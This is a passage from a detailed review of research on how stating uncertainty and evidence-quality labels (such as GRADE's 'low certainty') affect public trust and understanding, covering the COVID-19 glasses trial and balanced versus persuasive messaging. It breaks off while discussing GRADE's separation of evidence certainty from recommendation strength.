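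The table compares the results with van der Bles and colleagues' pooled results from the first four British experiments. The figures for the 12 countries are standardised differences, which can be read much like Cohen's d.

| Added to the estimate | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range, four British experiments | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Range, 12 countries | −0.11 | about −0.04 (not significant) |
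| Vague sentence, four British experiments | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Vague sentence, 12 countries | −0.19 | −0.09 |

In both sets of results, trust in the figure fell more than trust in the source, and the vague sentence lowered trust more than the range did. All the effects in the 12 countries were small. The vague sentence lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points on a 7-point scale, which only a very large sample could detect. The range lowered it by 0.06 points, but the interval for that effect also reaches 0.12, so the significance tests don't justify concluding that only the vague sentence lowers trust in the source. Which message people read explained 0.6% of the variation in trust in the figure and 0.1% in trust in the source.

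The vague sentence may have had less effect than in Britain because it made less difference to how uncertain the figure seemed (0.28, against 0.88 in the pooled British experiments). In the spring of 2020, people probably already knew that COVID-19 statistics were uncertain.

Kerr and colleagues then tested 2,309 British adults with figures for current deaths, about 555 a day, or for deaths expected in the following week, about 591 a day. The effects on trust were much the same for both, although the researchers had thought people might forgive uncertainty more readily when it was about the future. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the figure (d = 0.25), the range did not, and neither affected trust in the source.

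One explanation for the difference between ranges and vague sentences is ambiguity aversion. A range shows readers how wrong the number might be, whereas "some uncertainty" leaves them to guess. A range may also suggest that somebody competent has calculated the error. However, ranges can sometimes reduce trust in a source. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in which people who saw a range instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists.

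### Types of uncertainty in the research reviews

Experiments on uncertainty have used many kinds of statement, and reviewers have tried to explain the conflicting results by sorting the statements into types. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, covered 48 articles reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, and used four types: technical, deficient, consensus and scientific. None corresponds exactly to direct or indirect uncertainty.

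| Type | Typical statement | Closest match | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A range or a probability | Direct | A range may already allow for weak studies, as Turner and colleagues' adjusted intervals do |
| Deficient | Data are lacking, or the study had limitations | Indirect | The type also covers vague sentences about the number itself |
| Consensus | Experts or studies disagree | Either | Experts may disagree about the number or about how good the evidence is |
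| Scientific | Current findings may change | Indirect | This is true of all research, strong or weak |

The vague sentence in the 2020 experiments shows the problem with the category "deficient". Gustafson and Rice put the sentence there, but "it could be somewhat higher or lower" is about the number, so it expresses direct uncertainty. One reason such cases are hard to sort is that, according to the 2019 framework, experiments that merely mention uncertainty typically combine uncertainty about the claim with uncertainty about the evidence behind it.

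Gustafson and Rice found that statements of disagreement accounted for most of the negative effects. In their summary table, 17 of the 29 articles that tested such statements found a negative effect. Technical uncertainty had positive effects in 7 of 14 articles and, according to the review, no negative ones. The results for deficient uncertainty were mixed, and only four articles tested scientific uncertainty.

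The review's table has two entries that don't fit this summary. In one, an experiment on electromagnetic fields, a statement of disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In the other, from 1995, students who read ranges for the risk from chemical hazards thought the source more honest but less competent, yet the review counts this as a positive effect of technical uncertainty. The review also uses one code for the credibility of "the message/source", so its totals can't show whether people lost trust in the figure or in its publisher.

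"Negative" in this review means that people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow it. That is a bad result if the evidence is strong, but it may be the right response if the evidence is weak. The experiments would need to record how good the evidence really was to show which negative effects were mistakes.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled the results of 43 articles instead of counting positive and negative findings.

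| Type | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | d = 0.09 | Not significant |
| Consensus | Not significant | d = −0.12 |
| Technical | Not significant | d = −0.15 |

"Epistemic" here probably covers gaps in knowledge and the provisional nature of science. Van der Bles and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include their numerical ranges.

All of these effects are very small. The negative effect of technical uncertainty on attitudes conflicts with the earlier review, possibly because counting findings can miss an effect too small for individual experiments to detect. For example, a range with an estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the figure in any of the first four British experiments, but the pooled effect of −0.15 was significant.

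Guo and colleagues also found that the effects depended on the subject, the length of the text and how uncomfortable a country's culture is with uncertainty. Kerr and colleagues considered whether culture could explain why the range lowered trust in the figure more in South Korea than elsewhere. South Korea ranks high on an index of discomfort with uncertainty, but so do Japan and France, which showed no similar pattern.

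### What the control group reads

The 2026 meta-analysis by Dries and colleagues covered only trust in the source. They found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty across 28 studies, 23 of which had null results. They also found no overall effect in the seven studies without major design flaws.

One of their criticisms concerns the control groups. Some read a message that expressed certainty, while others read a message that merely left uncertainty out. These are different comparisons, because

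uncertain − certain = (uncertain − silent) + (silent − certain)

where each word stands for the average trust of people who read that kind of message. If a confident message earns more trust than a silent one, an experiment with a confident control group will find a larger drop than an experiment with a silent one, even when the uncertain message is identical.

In the fatality-rate study of July 2020, labelling the quality of the evidence "low" reduced trust in the figure by 0.46 points compared with no label and by 0.69 points compared with a "high" label.

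The two comparisons answer different questions. A newspaper deciding whether to add a caveat to a plain report needs the comparison with a report that doesn't mention uncertainty, while one deciding whether to tone down a confident report needs the comparison with a report that expresses certainty. *Too sure or not sure enough?* (Strydhorst and Landrum, 2026) makes the second comparison, using American journalism that portrayed brain imaging as either full of uncertainty or close to a breakthrough. According to its subtitle, trust may depend on whether scientists' uncertainty matches what knowledgeable readers will tolerate.

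A control message can also convey uncertainty, which makes the difference between the groups smaller. Kerr and colleagues wrote "about 17%" in every version to make the sentence read naturally. They acknowledge that "about" might have signalled uncertainty, though earlier tests of single words suggest readers barely notice them.

Dries and colleagues also note that most studies used fictitious settings with no real communicator. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report imprecise data*, a summary for journalists, reports that 27 of the 28 did so and that 15 named no specific source. People who have never heard of a source, or can't tell who it is, can judge it only by the text in front of them, so their answers about the source may be little more than a second rating of the message. A real agency with years of good or bad publicity might gain or lose less trust from one sentence.

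### When the evidence agrees with the reader

An average effect of zero can also hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, predicted that stating uncertainty would lower trust when the evidence agreed with a reader's existing beliefs and raise it when the evidence contradicted them. They reasoned that doubt makes evidence for a belief seem less supportive and evidence against it less threatening.

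Testing this required people with opposing beliefs and evidence pointing both ways. A first study, in September 2023, asked 601 Americans how safe they thought mRNA COVID-19 vaccines were. Participants then read that a scientific institute had or had not found a link between the vaccines and Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. Half of each group also read that the finding was uncertain because data were missing. A second study, in January 2024, asked 1,001 Americans whether extreme weather had become more common, then told them that hurricanes in the United States had or had not become more frequent since 1900.

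The researchers gave each person a consistency score, which was high if the evidence matched the person's belief. They then estimated how the effect of stating uncertainty varied with that score. For trust in the information in the second study, the published coefficients give

effect of stating uncertainty = 0.02 − 0.40 × consistency

with both trust and consistency measured in standard deviations from the average. For someone of average consistency the effect is practically zero. The next table does the same calculation for people one standard deviation below and above the average.

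| Effect of stating uncertainty on | Evidence conflicts with belief | Evidence fits belief |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the information, vaccines | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Trust in the source, vaccines | +0.34 | −0.18 |
| Trust in the information, hurricanes | +0.42 | −0.38 |
| Trust in the source, hurricanes | +0.53 | −0.29 |

All the effects are in the predicted direction, although the −0.18 could be due to chance. When no uncertainty was stated, people trusted evidence that agreed with their beliefs much more than evidence that didn't. Stating the uncertainty narrowed this gap in the vaccine study and almost closed it in the hurricane study. It therefore made people with opposing beliefs more similar in their trust, although some researchers had feared it would make them less so.

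The vaccine study supports the prediction less fully. The pattern appeared when people read that there was no link with Bell's palsy, but not when they read that there was one. The researchers suggest this was because the "link" group was too small and had too few people with strong opinions. The larger hurricane study found the pattern for both versions of the evidence, although it was stronger among people who doubted that extreme weather had increased. Both studies deliberately over-sampled people with strong views, so more of the general public would fall in the middle, where uncertainty made little difference.

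In the 2020 migration experiment, by contrast, prior attitudes did not change how people responded to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suggest that its message was not controversial enough. Unlike the claim that "vaccines are linked to facial paralysis", a net migration figure of 101,000 doesn't clearly support or contradict anyone's existing views.

Trust didn't determine what people went on to believe. When the finding of no link came with uncertainty, people who thought vaccines safe trusted it less and became more inclined to believe in a link, moving away from their earlier view. This is a reason to be cautious about the previous section's chain from label to trust to decision, since a statement about the evidence may change people's minds in ways that don't depend on trust.

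### How much carries over to quality labels

Almost none of this research tested a quality label such as "quality of evidence: low". Gustafson and Rice list all 48 of their articles in a table, and none of the entries describes such a label. Neither their four types nor Guo and colleagues' three types include one, and the abstract of the 2026 meta-analysis mentions no result for one. Schneider and colleagues' fatality-rate experiments named no source, so they could add little to a synthesis about trust in sources.

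The British and 12-country experiments dealt with direct uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues call for research on how people respond to information about the quality of the evidence. Kerr and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to statements about poor research or a lack of data.

The label experiments measured trust in the figure directly. A "low" label reduced it by a d of about 0.3, more than a range did in the British experiments but less than the vague sentence did.

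Trust in the source is harder to predict. The results for the vague sentence seem a better guide than those for the range, because readers of a "low quality" label must also guess how wrong the number might be. So a label might lower trust in the source by a d of 0.1 or 0.2. But readers also learn from a label that somebody has checked the evidence, which could make the source look more competent.

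Dries and colleagues' experiments on prior beliefs may be the closest comparison, because they attributed the uncertainty to missing data or limitations in the method, reasons a reviewer might give for a low rating. If their result carries over, rating the evidence that masks work as "low" quality would reduce trust among people who like masks and raise it among people who don't. Schneider and colleagues' eye-protection experiments were unlikely to find this effect because they tested a precaution that few people had firm opinions about.

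Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that set out risks, benefits, uncertainties and the quality of the evidence. Readers who were sceptical or neutral about the subject trusted the balanced messages more, and supporters trusted both kinds equally. The balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so the study can't show how much of the difference in trust came from disclosing the quality of the evidence.

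Labels also make trust in the source harder to measure, because they often come from someone other than the producer of the evidence. Cochrane's reviewers rate trials that other people ran, and a journalist may then report the rating. A reader who sees "low" could reasonably think less of the trials and more of the reviewers, so anyone asking about trust in "the source" would need to specify which source they meant. The BBC experiment distinguished statisticians from journalists. A similar experiment with labels could name the researchers and the reviewers, randomly assign readers to see a "low" rating, a "high" rating or none, and measure trust in the figure and in each group. Finding out what happens to trust when the figure later changes would require a follow-up.

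## What readers understand from a quality label

Most of the label experiments measured how people reacted to a statement about evidence. Replacing "high" with "low" cut trust in the eye-protection figure by about 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, but this doesn't show that people knew what "low" meant. Two readers may both rate the figure 4, one because she knows that weak studies can greatly overestimate or underestimate an effect, and the other because he thinks "low" describes how well goggles work. The second reader would wrongly conclude that a treatment with a tiny effect works well if the evidence were labeled "high".

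### Testing for understanding

The easiest way to test whether readers understand a quality label is to ask them. Schneider and colleagues did this when they compared "quality" with "certainty", and participants said both words were fairly easy to understand. Such ratings mostly measure how comfortable people feel, and people can feel comfortable with a wrong interpretation.

A question with a correct answer is a better test of understanding, but someone has to decide which answer is correct. That is simple for a percentage. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a study in which 97% of 203 people could read percentages off a table of a drug's benefits. For "low certainty", the correct answer is a degree of doubt, and sensible people may disagree about how much doubt is right.

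Researchers can also give people a choice that should depend on the evidence, and count how many choose as a well-informed person would. They then don't have to define the right amount of doubt. However, some people will choose well for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Letters, symbols and padlocks

In 2003, when GRADE's developers were choosing whether to express grades as letters, numbers, symbols or words, they had little evidence to guide them. Schünemann, Best and colleagues looked for evaluations of how well the intended readers understood grading systems in health care and found none.

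Several of the same researchers then ran a trial with 84 people at a community health education programme (Akl, Maroun and colleagues, 2007, *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations*). For the quality of evidence, 91% understood symbols and 95% understood letters. The trial was too small to tell those two figures apart, but people rated the letters as easier to understand. For the strength of a recommendation, meaning how firmly a guideline advises a treatment, 74% understood symbols and only 14% understood numbers, perhaps because a number doesn't show whether 1 is the best grade or the worst.

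Scores above 90% suggest that ratings are easy to read when readers know they are looking at a rating of evidence. Brick and Freeman (2021) removed that context in *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers* by showing icons without labels to 252 members of the British public and 452 people on the mailing lists of the What Works Centres, which summarise research for public services. Participants chose a meaning for each icon from 12 options.

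| Icon for evidence quality | What Works users who got it right | Public who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Three icons then in use | 9% to 14% | 1% to 8% |
| Microscopes in filled or empty squares (not in use) | 63% | 58% |

One of the three icons was a set of locks, like the Education Endowment Foundation's padlocks, and people most commonly took it to mean "data security". Toolkit users are unlikely to make this mistake because a toolkit normally prints a heading above its icons. But a padlock evidently adds nothing to the heading, though a microscope might. About half of the What Works users didn't finish the survey, and those who did may have been more motivated.

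Brick and Freeman also tested a summary from another organisation, Conservation Evidence, that read "Effectiveness: 67%". This percentage mixed direct and indirect uncertainty by combining expert judgements of how well a measure worked, whether it did harm and how certain the evidence was. Only 6% of the What Works users and 5% of the public chose that explanation from five options, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The most common answer was that the measure worked 67 times out of 100.

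Participants wanted to know about evidence quality. Both groups ranked 13 kinds of information about a policy, and on average each put effectiveness first, evidence quality second and uncertainty around the estimate eleventh.

### Explaining what nobody knows about a drug

A sentence about what the evidence lacks can replace a label. Schwartz and Woloshin tested this in a national trial of 2,944 American adults, published in 2011. According to the summary in Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% of participants wrongly believed that the US Food and Drug Administration approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. These participants misread official approval, which was a kind of quality label for them.

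Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. One was known to reduce heart attacks, but the other was known only to lower cholesterol. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of what patients care about. GRADE would count relying on it as indirectness. Participants also chose between two heartburn drugs that worked equally well, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. A randomly chosen third read no explanation. Another third read that surrogates don't always translate into benefits for patients, or that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe. The rest read the same explanation plus advice on which kind of drug to ask for.

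| Chose the drug with better evidence | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Heartburn drugs | 34% | 53% | 53% |

Adding advice to the explanation had no further effect, so people could apparently work out for themselves what the explanation implied. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform readers without telling them what to do. But 29% still chose the cholesterol drug with no proven effect on heart attacks, and almost half chose the newer heartburn drug. Some of them may have understood the explanation and had other reasons for their choice.

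Comparing two drugs is also easier than judging one. A reader who learns that drug A has a longer record than drug B doesn't need to know how much to doubt B. Most published estimates come without a comparison, as the eye-protection figure did. The idea of stating gaps in the evidence has lasted, though. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a 2026 review, recommends telling patients when a new cancer drug lacks evidence that it lengthens life.

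### Three ways to describe the glasses trial

Woloshin later worked with Norwegian researchers on the two experiments, mentioned earlier, about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* (2025), by Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether the public understands a statement about evidence quality. The protocol, *Communicating uncertainty about the effects of wearing glasses* (2022), set understanding as the main outcome before the experiments began.

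Participants read a summary of the Norwegian glasses trial, in which 9.6% of people told to wear glasses reported a positive test, compared with 11.5% of the others. These figures are higher than those for officially registered cases because they are based on self-reported tests. The researchers wrote three versions of the sentence about the benefit, and the submitted manuscript by Woloshin and colleagues gives the exact words.

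| Version | Statement of the benefit |
|---|---|
| No explicit statement of uncertainty | Glasses "may reduce your chance of getting COVID a little" |
| Plain language | The same, followed by "but we are not very confident about this" |
| GRADE wording | Glasses "may slightly reduce" the chance, followed by two of GRADE's four symbols and "low certainty evidence" |

Half of the participants also saw a margin of error, which made six groups in each country. All participants, including those given no explicit statement of quality, read the word "may", GRADE's standard verb for low-certainty evidence. The experiments therefore tested whether readers need an explicit statement as well as the verb.

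In April and May 2023, Holst and colleagues recruited people who didn't normally wear glasses. They excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes, failed an attention check or turned out to wear glasses. This left 543 of the 730 Americans they had randomly assigned (26% removed) and 452 of the 497 Norwegians (9% removed). The share removed ranged from 22% to 29% across the six American groups, so the exclusions probably did not distort the comparisons much. But a website's readers include careless people, so the American scores may be higher than ordinary readers would achieve.

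For the main question, people rated how sure they were about the effect of glasses on their risk of COVID-19. The options were "very sure", "mixed but more sure than unsure", "mixed but more unsure than sure" and "very unsure". The researchers counted the third as correct.

| Correct answers | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
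| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |

Without a margin of error, plain language produced the highest score in both countries. Of the Americans who read it, 37 were right and 62 wrong, compared with 18 and 68 of those who read no explicit statement, which gives an odds ratio of

(37/62) / (18/68) = 2.25

The odds ratio for the two countries together was 1.82, with an interval from 1.16 to 2.88. When the summary included a margin of error, the advantage of plain language disappeared because more of the people who read it answered "very unsure". Holst and colleagues think that a small effect, an admission of low confidence and a range that included zero together made the evidence seem worse than it was. That summary also listed two reasons for the low rating instead of one. Holst and colleagues cite a German trial, *Communicating Uncertainty in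 Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter and colleagues, 2020), in which people who read three sources of uncertainty thought a drug was less effective than people who read two.

The wrong answers differed by country. Across all six groups, about 57% of Americans said they were very sure or more sure than unsure, compared with 30% of Norwegians. 25% of Norwegians said they were very unsure, compared with 16% of Americans. American readers were therefore mostly too confident, while some Norwegians were too confident and others too doubtful. Translation may partly explain the difference. "May reduce" became *kan muligens redusere*, "can possibly reduce", which sounds more doubtful, so even the Norwegian version without an explicit statement contained a warning.

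### Was the answer key right?

The main question asked how sure readers were, which can differ from how sure the evidence allows them to be. Someone who understood the summary but was already convinced that glasses can't stop a virus might answer "very sure". The same problem affected a question about harms. The summary reported moderate confidence that glasses caused no serious harm, such as a bad fall due to reduced vision. Only 31% of Americans and 14% of Norwegians gave the intended answer, and the wording made little difference. About a third of Norwegians were very sure, and Holst and colleagues suggest that they found serious harm from glasses implausible. That is a reasonable use of background knowledge, although it counted as an error.

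In a second question about the benefit, people said whether they agreed that not enough was known to be sure about the effect. The correct answer here was to agree, and most people did.

| Agreed that not enough was known (no margin shown) | US | Norway | Odds ratio, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit statement | 67% | 81% | |
| Plain language | 89% | 82% | 2.05 (1.17 to 3.57) |
| GRADE wording | 80% | 79% | 1.34 (0.79 to 2.28) |

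The odds ratio for plain language was 3.86 in the US and 1.02 in Norway, so the combined figure describes neither country well. In Norway, so many people agreed even without a statement that there was little room for improvement. Some people also tend to agree with any survey item, which would raise all the percentages.

Among Americans who read no explicit statement, 67% knew that the evidence was incomplete but only 21% chose the right degree of doubt. Most readers seem to notice that something is uncertain, but far fewer can tell how uncertain it is, which is the difference between a "low" rating and a "moderate" one.

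### The margin of error

Participants who saw the margin read that glasses might reduce the risk by as much as 3.9 percentage points or increase it by as much as 0.1. Participants then chose the statement that best fitted the information they had been given. The researchers' answer was that glasses may reduce the chance of COVID-19 a little but might increase it a little. Among those who had seen the margin, 27% of Norwegians and 28% of Americans chose this answer, compared with about 2% of those who hadn't.

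Nearly three quarters of people failed the question, but it marked at least one defensible answer as wrong. That answer was that glasses may reduce the chance a little "but might have no effect". It is defensible because the range includes zero and its upper end is an increase of one infection per thousand people. The answer that glasses might reduce the chance a lot isn't absurd either, because 3.9 points is a third of 11.5%. Probably more than 27% of people understood the range.

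The people who saw no margin had no information about the range, so they should have answered "don't know", but only 5% did. Almost everybody else picked one of the statements, which suggests that readers who don't get a range make one up.

### Reacting without understanding

The experiments also asked whether people would wear glasses, or recommend them, if COVID-19 cases surged. In Norway, 23% of people who read neither an explicit statement nor a margin said this was likely. The share was 14 to 19 percentage points lower among people who read plain language, with or without the margin, and among people who read the GRADE wording without it. In the US, the share was 36% among people who read neither a statement nor a margin, and about 21 points lower among those who read either wording with the margin. These differences are large compared with the small changes in intention in the eye-protection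 experiments.

Some of these changes happened without any gain in understanding. Norwegians who read the GRADE wording without a margin became much less willing to wear glasses, but they scored no better on how sure to be, or on whether enough was known, than people who had read no explicit statement. A label can evidently put people off without helping them understand what is wrong with the evidence. If the reviewers had mistakenly rated good evidence for an important precaution "low", many readers would presumably have been put off too.

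Changes in trust were smaller and less consistent. In Norway, adding the margin to a statement about uncertainty made the information seem less trustworthy, most clearly with plain language. In the US, the drop could have been due to chance. In both countries, people found the plain-language summary somewhat less helpful, and some found the decision harder. That may be the correct reaction to weak evidence, but an editor who chose the wording by reader satisfaction would have rejected the version that people understood best.

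Readers' opinions of the summary were also a poor guide to how well they understood it. Across all groups, 75% of Americans felt that it had helped them make an informed decision about a surge, compared with 58% of Norwegians. But only 27% of Americans had answered the main question correctly, compared with 45% of Norwegians.

### Which wording to use

Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language works better than no explicit statement, and that GRADE wording does not clearly do so. This doesn't prove that plain language beats GRADE wording, and the two could be equally good. Pooling the published counts for the groups without a margin gives an odds ratio of about 1.35 in favour of plain language, with an interval from roughly 0.9 to 2.1. Plain language is still the safer choice, since it scored higher in both countries and readers don't need to know what reviewers mean by "certainty".

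Other recent trials of health messages have mostly not tested what readers understand from a quality label. *A multimethods randomized trial found that plain language version* reports that adults understood health recommendations better in plain language, which supports using plain language but not any particular phrase about evidence. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* (2026) added "may" to some messages about alcohol and cancer but studied whether people resented the messages. *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions* (2026) compared a Cochrane summary table with two kinds of chart among 2,178 adults, and mainly measured how conflicted they felt about choosing a treatment.

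The drug trial results suggest adding what the evidence lacks to the statement of confidence. The glasses summary, for example, might add that participants knew whether they were wearing glasses, which could have changed how they behaved or what they reported. Holst and colleagues explained the low rating under a separate tab, but they don't know how many people opened it. Nobody seems to have compared a summary that includes the explanation in its main text with one that gives only the statement of confidence.

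Most readers still misunderstand even the best wording so far. Without a margin of error, 44% of the people who read plain language in the two countries answered the main question correctly, compared with 37% for GRADE wording and 31% for no explicit statement. Plain language thus helped about 13 more readers in every 100 than no explicit statement did.

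## The case for always stating weak evidence, and the objections

Many risk communication researchers think it is wrong to print an estimate without saying that the evidence behind it is weak, although readers often misunderstand such statements and an editor could reasonably decide to leave them out. Their argument combines claims that experiments can test with claims about what communicators owe their readers.

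1. Readers who see an estimate without any comment on the evidence assume that the evidence is better than it is.
2. This assumption changes what they believe and do.
3. A communicator who knows this and keeps quiet about weak evidence misleads them.
4. People are entitled to make informed choices, and misleading them prevents that.
5. So communicators should always say when the evidence is weak.

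### Who makes the argument

In 2020 Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and three colleagues published *Five rules for evidence communication* in *Nature*. They advise communicators to inform people instead of persuading them, to offer balance but not false balance, to disclose uncertainties, to state the quality of the evidence, and to correct likely misinformation in advance. The rules on uncertainties and quality correspond roughly to direct and indirect uncertainty. The rule against false balance also requires communicators to say when a finding is well supported.

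In *Communicating Uncertainty*, a 2012 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes a "duty to inform". He thinks experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know". People who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess, and they may guess too low or too high. In October 2005 Fischhoff and his colleagues asked public health experts how likely it was that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%. Technology experts preparing for the same meeting gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks this was probably because they had noticed how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. His example is about a probability, but readers can misjudge evidence quality in the same way.

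The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, so she argues that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life" and that trust should depend on whether it is deserved. On this view, a "low" label works as it should when it reduces trust in a weak figure. O'Neill also calls for "intelligent openness", which the psychologist Charlotte Dries, interviewed in Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), takes to mean that information should be understandable, usable and open to checking, and that scientists shouldn't overburden the public with uncertainties nobody can use.

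### How far off readers' guesses are

The extent to which readers assume that evidence is good seems to vary with the setting, as the FDA's results for foods and supplements suggested. But the argument depends only on people trusting a poorly supported figure more when nobody tells them it is poorly supported. The experiments by Schneider and colleagues support this, whether readers assumed the evidence was good or never thought about it.

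*Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* (Brown, de Barra and Earp, 2022) argues that the research literature exaggerates the benefits of medicine, which is a reason to think that guesses about medicine usually err on the optimistic side. Researchers can choose which results to report, and journals prefer favourable ones. One study the paper cites found that published reports typically leave out 64% of the adverse events recorded in trial documents. In another, 40% of 363 articles that retested medical practices already in use found the newer practice no better than the one it had replaced. That percentage may overstate the problem, since researchers are more likely to retest practices they doubt. Doctors seldom correct these exaggerations. In 1,057 consultations, they discussed uncertainty for 1% of basic decisions and 17% of complex ones.

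The effect of all this on decisions is less certain, because the label experiments recorded only what people said they would do.

### When silence misleads

No experiment can prove that keeping quiet about weak evidence is wrong. Brown and colleagues argue that most ethical theories condemn deception, including by omission, and that misleading people unintentionally may also be wrong if the communicator could have foreseen it. The experiments make this foreseeable. Professional codes also oblige doctors to be open about what they know. Britain's General Medical Council, for example, requires them to be honest and open.

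Others share these concerns but are more cautious about the conclusion. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, argue that leaving out uncertainty shares features with deception and manipulation, then ask whether the goals of public health might justify it. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* defends informing people over persuading them, but leaves open whether persuasion is generally impermissible.

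The reasoning about foreseeable mistakes also applies to labels. If a health agency knows that many readers will take "low certainty" to mean "doesn't work", printing those words without explanation misleads them too. Anyone who objects to silence on these grounds should also object to a label that only specialists understand correctly. The agency's duty would be to get readers to understand that the evidence is weak, which is harder than mentioning it.

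### Balanced and persuasive messages compared

A common worry is that openness reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together in two experiments published in 2022. In the first, run in April 2021, 2,928 British adults under 50 who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine read one of three messages. A persuasive message, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and encouraged people to have one. A balanced message presented vaccination as a personal choice and gave results from a typical trial, the frequency of side effects, a range for effectiveness and a note that nobody knew how long protection would last. The third message differed only slightly from the persuasive one, so the main comparison was between the first two, which 1,959 people read.

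The second experiment asked 1,034 adults about a new nuclear power plant. The persuasive message used government documents, and the balanced message also mentioned the plant's high cost and the problem of storing waste. Participants rated the information and the people responsible for it from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Persuasive | Balanced | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, trust in the information | 5.28 | 5.39 | 0.08 |
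| Vaccines, trust in its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power, trust in the information | 4.70 | 4.92 | 0.17* |
| Nuclear power, trust in its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 | 0.20* |

*Statistically significant.

So openness did not reduce average trust on either subject. The researchers had also measured people's opinions beforehand, and their published coefficients show how the balanced message's advantage depended on those opinions. The next table gives that advantage, in standard deviations of trust, for people whose opinions were one standard deviation less favourable than average, average, and one standard deviation more favourable.

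| Advantage of the balanced message | Less favourable | Average | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, trust in the information | +0.18 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Vaccines, trust in its producers | +0.21 | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Nuclear power, trust in the information | +0.46 | +0.22 | −0.02 |
| Nuclear power, trust in its producers | +0.45 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

Most people in the vaccine study already thought well of vaccines, so "less favourable" there means roughly neutral. The 14% with the most favourable opinions trusted the persuasive message slightly more. Someone who writes only for supporters may therefore never notice that a persuasive style makes other readers trust the message less.

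These results support openness in general better than they support quality labels. The balanced vaccine message said that its figures came from clinical trials, which reflects well on the evidence. The nuclear message described only the evidence for the number of jobs the plant would create as low quality. Neither experiment tested what happens when a communicator admits that the evidence for the main claim is weak.

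The nuclear experiment also gave advocates of persuasion some evidence. People who read the persuasive message trusted it less than others trusted the balanced one, but they supported the plant more. Kerr and colleagues didn't measure support beforehand, so they couldn't tell whether the persuasive message had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it. Vaccination intentions didn't differ between the two kinds of message.

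### The case for saying less

A cheap, low-risk precaution can be worth taking on weak evidence, because it may prevent an illness, and if it doesn't, people have only been inconvenienced. Labeling the evidence "low" quality can discourage people from taking the precaution, either because they think the label means it doesn't work or because the label puts them off, as it did some readers of the glasses summaries.

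An invented example shows what this could cost in an emergency. Suppose a health agency is addressing a million people who each have a 10% chance of infection. It recommends a precaution that has a 30% chance of working, and if it works it cuts the risk to 8%. Suppose also that admitting the weak evidence reduces the share of people who comply by 5 percentage points, or 50,000 people. The expected number of extra infections is

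50,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 300

and some of those people may die. Infections also spread, so people who never read the message bear part of the cost.

Several studies suggest that openness could reduce compliance. Petersen and colleagues reported in 2021 that openness about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines reduced acceptance of them, although it increased trust. Gretton and Mastroianni's *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment in Spain in which uncertain language about an imaginary H7N3 flu outbreak lowered trust in the health ministry, even when the message explained that uncertainty is normal. People were also less willing to be vaccinated after reading the 2025 page on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Microbiologist's *Changes in CDC communication undermine public trust in vaccines* reports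 that vaccine messages emphasising uncertainty lowered trust in the agency too. The CDC findings are a weaker objection than they seem, because the evidence on vaccine safety is strong and stressing doubt about it breaks the rule against false balance.

Brown and colleagues reply that doubts about effectiveness probably aren't the main reason people ignore medical advice. About half of patients with chronic illnesses don't take their treatment as prescribed, for reasons that include cost, complicated regimens and poor explanations. They add that some patients are right to refuse, since a treatment with doubtful benefits and unpleasant side effects may not be worth having. This argument works well when only the patient bears the consequences, but less well for an infectious disease, where one person's refusal puts others at risk.

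### A strong recommendation on very weak evidence

GRADE's developers reject the objection's assumption that a health agency has to choose between admitting weak evidence and giving firm advice. Guideline panels that use GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence, then separately make a recommendation that is either strong or weak (many panels now say "conditional" instead of "weak"). Its strength depends on that certainty, the balance of benefits and harms, cost and what patients value.

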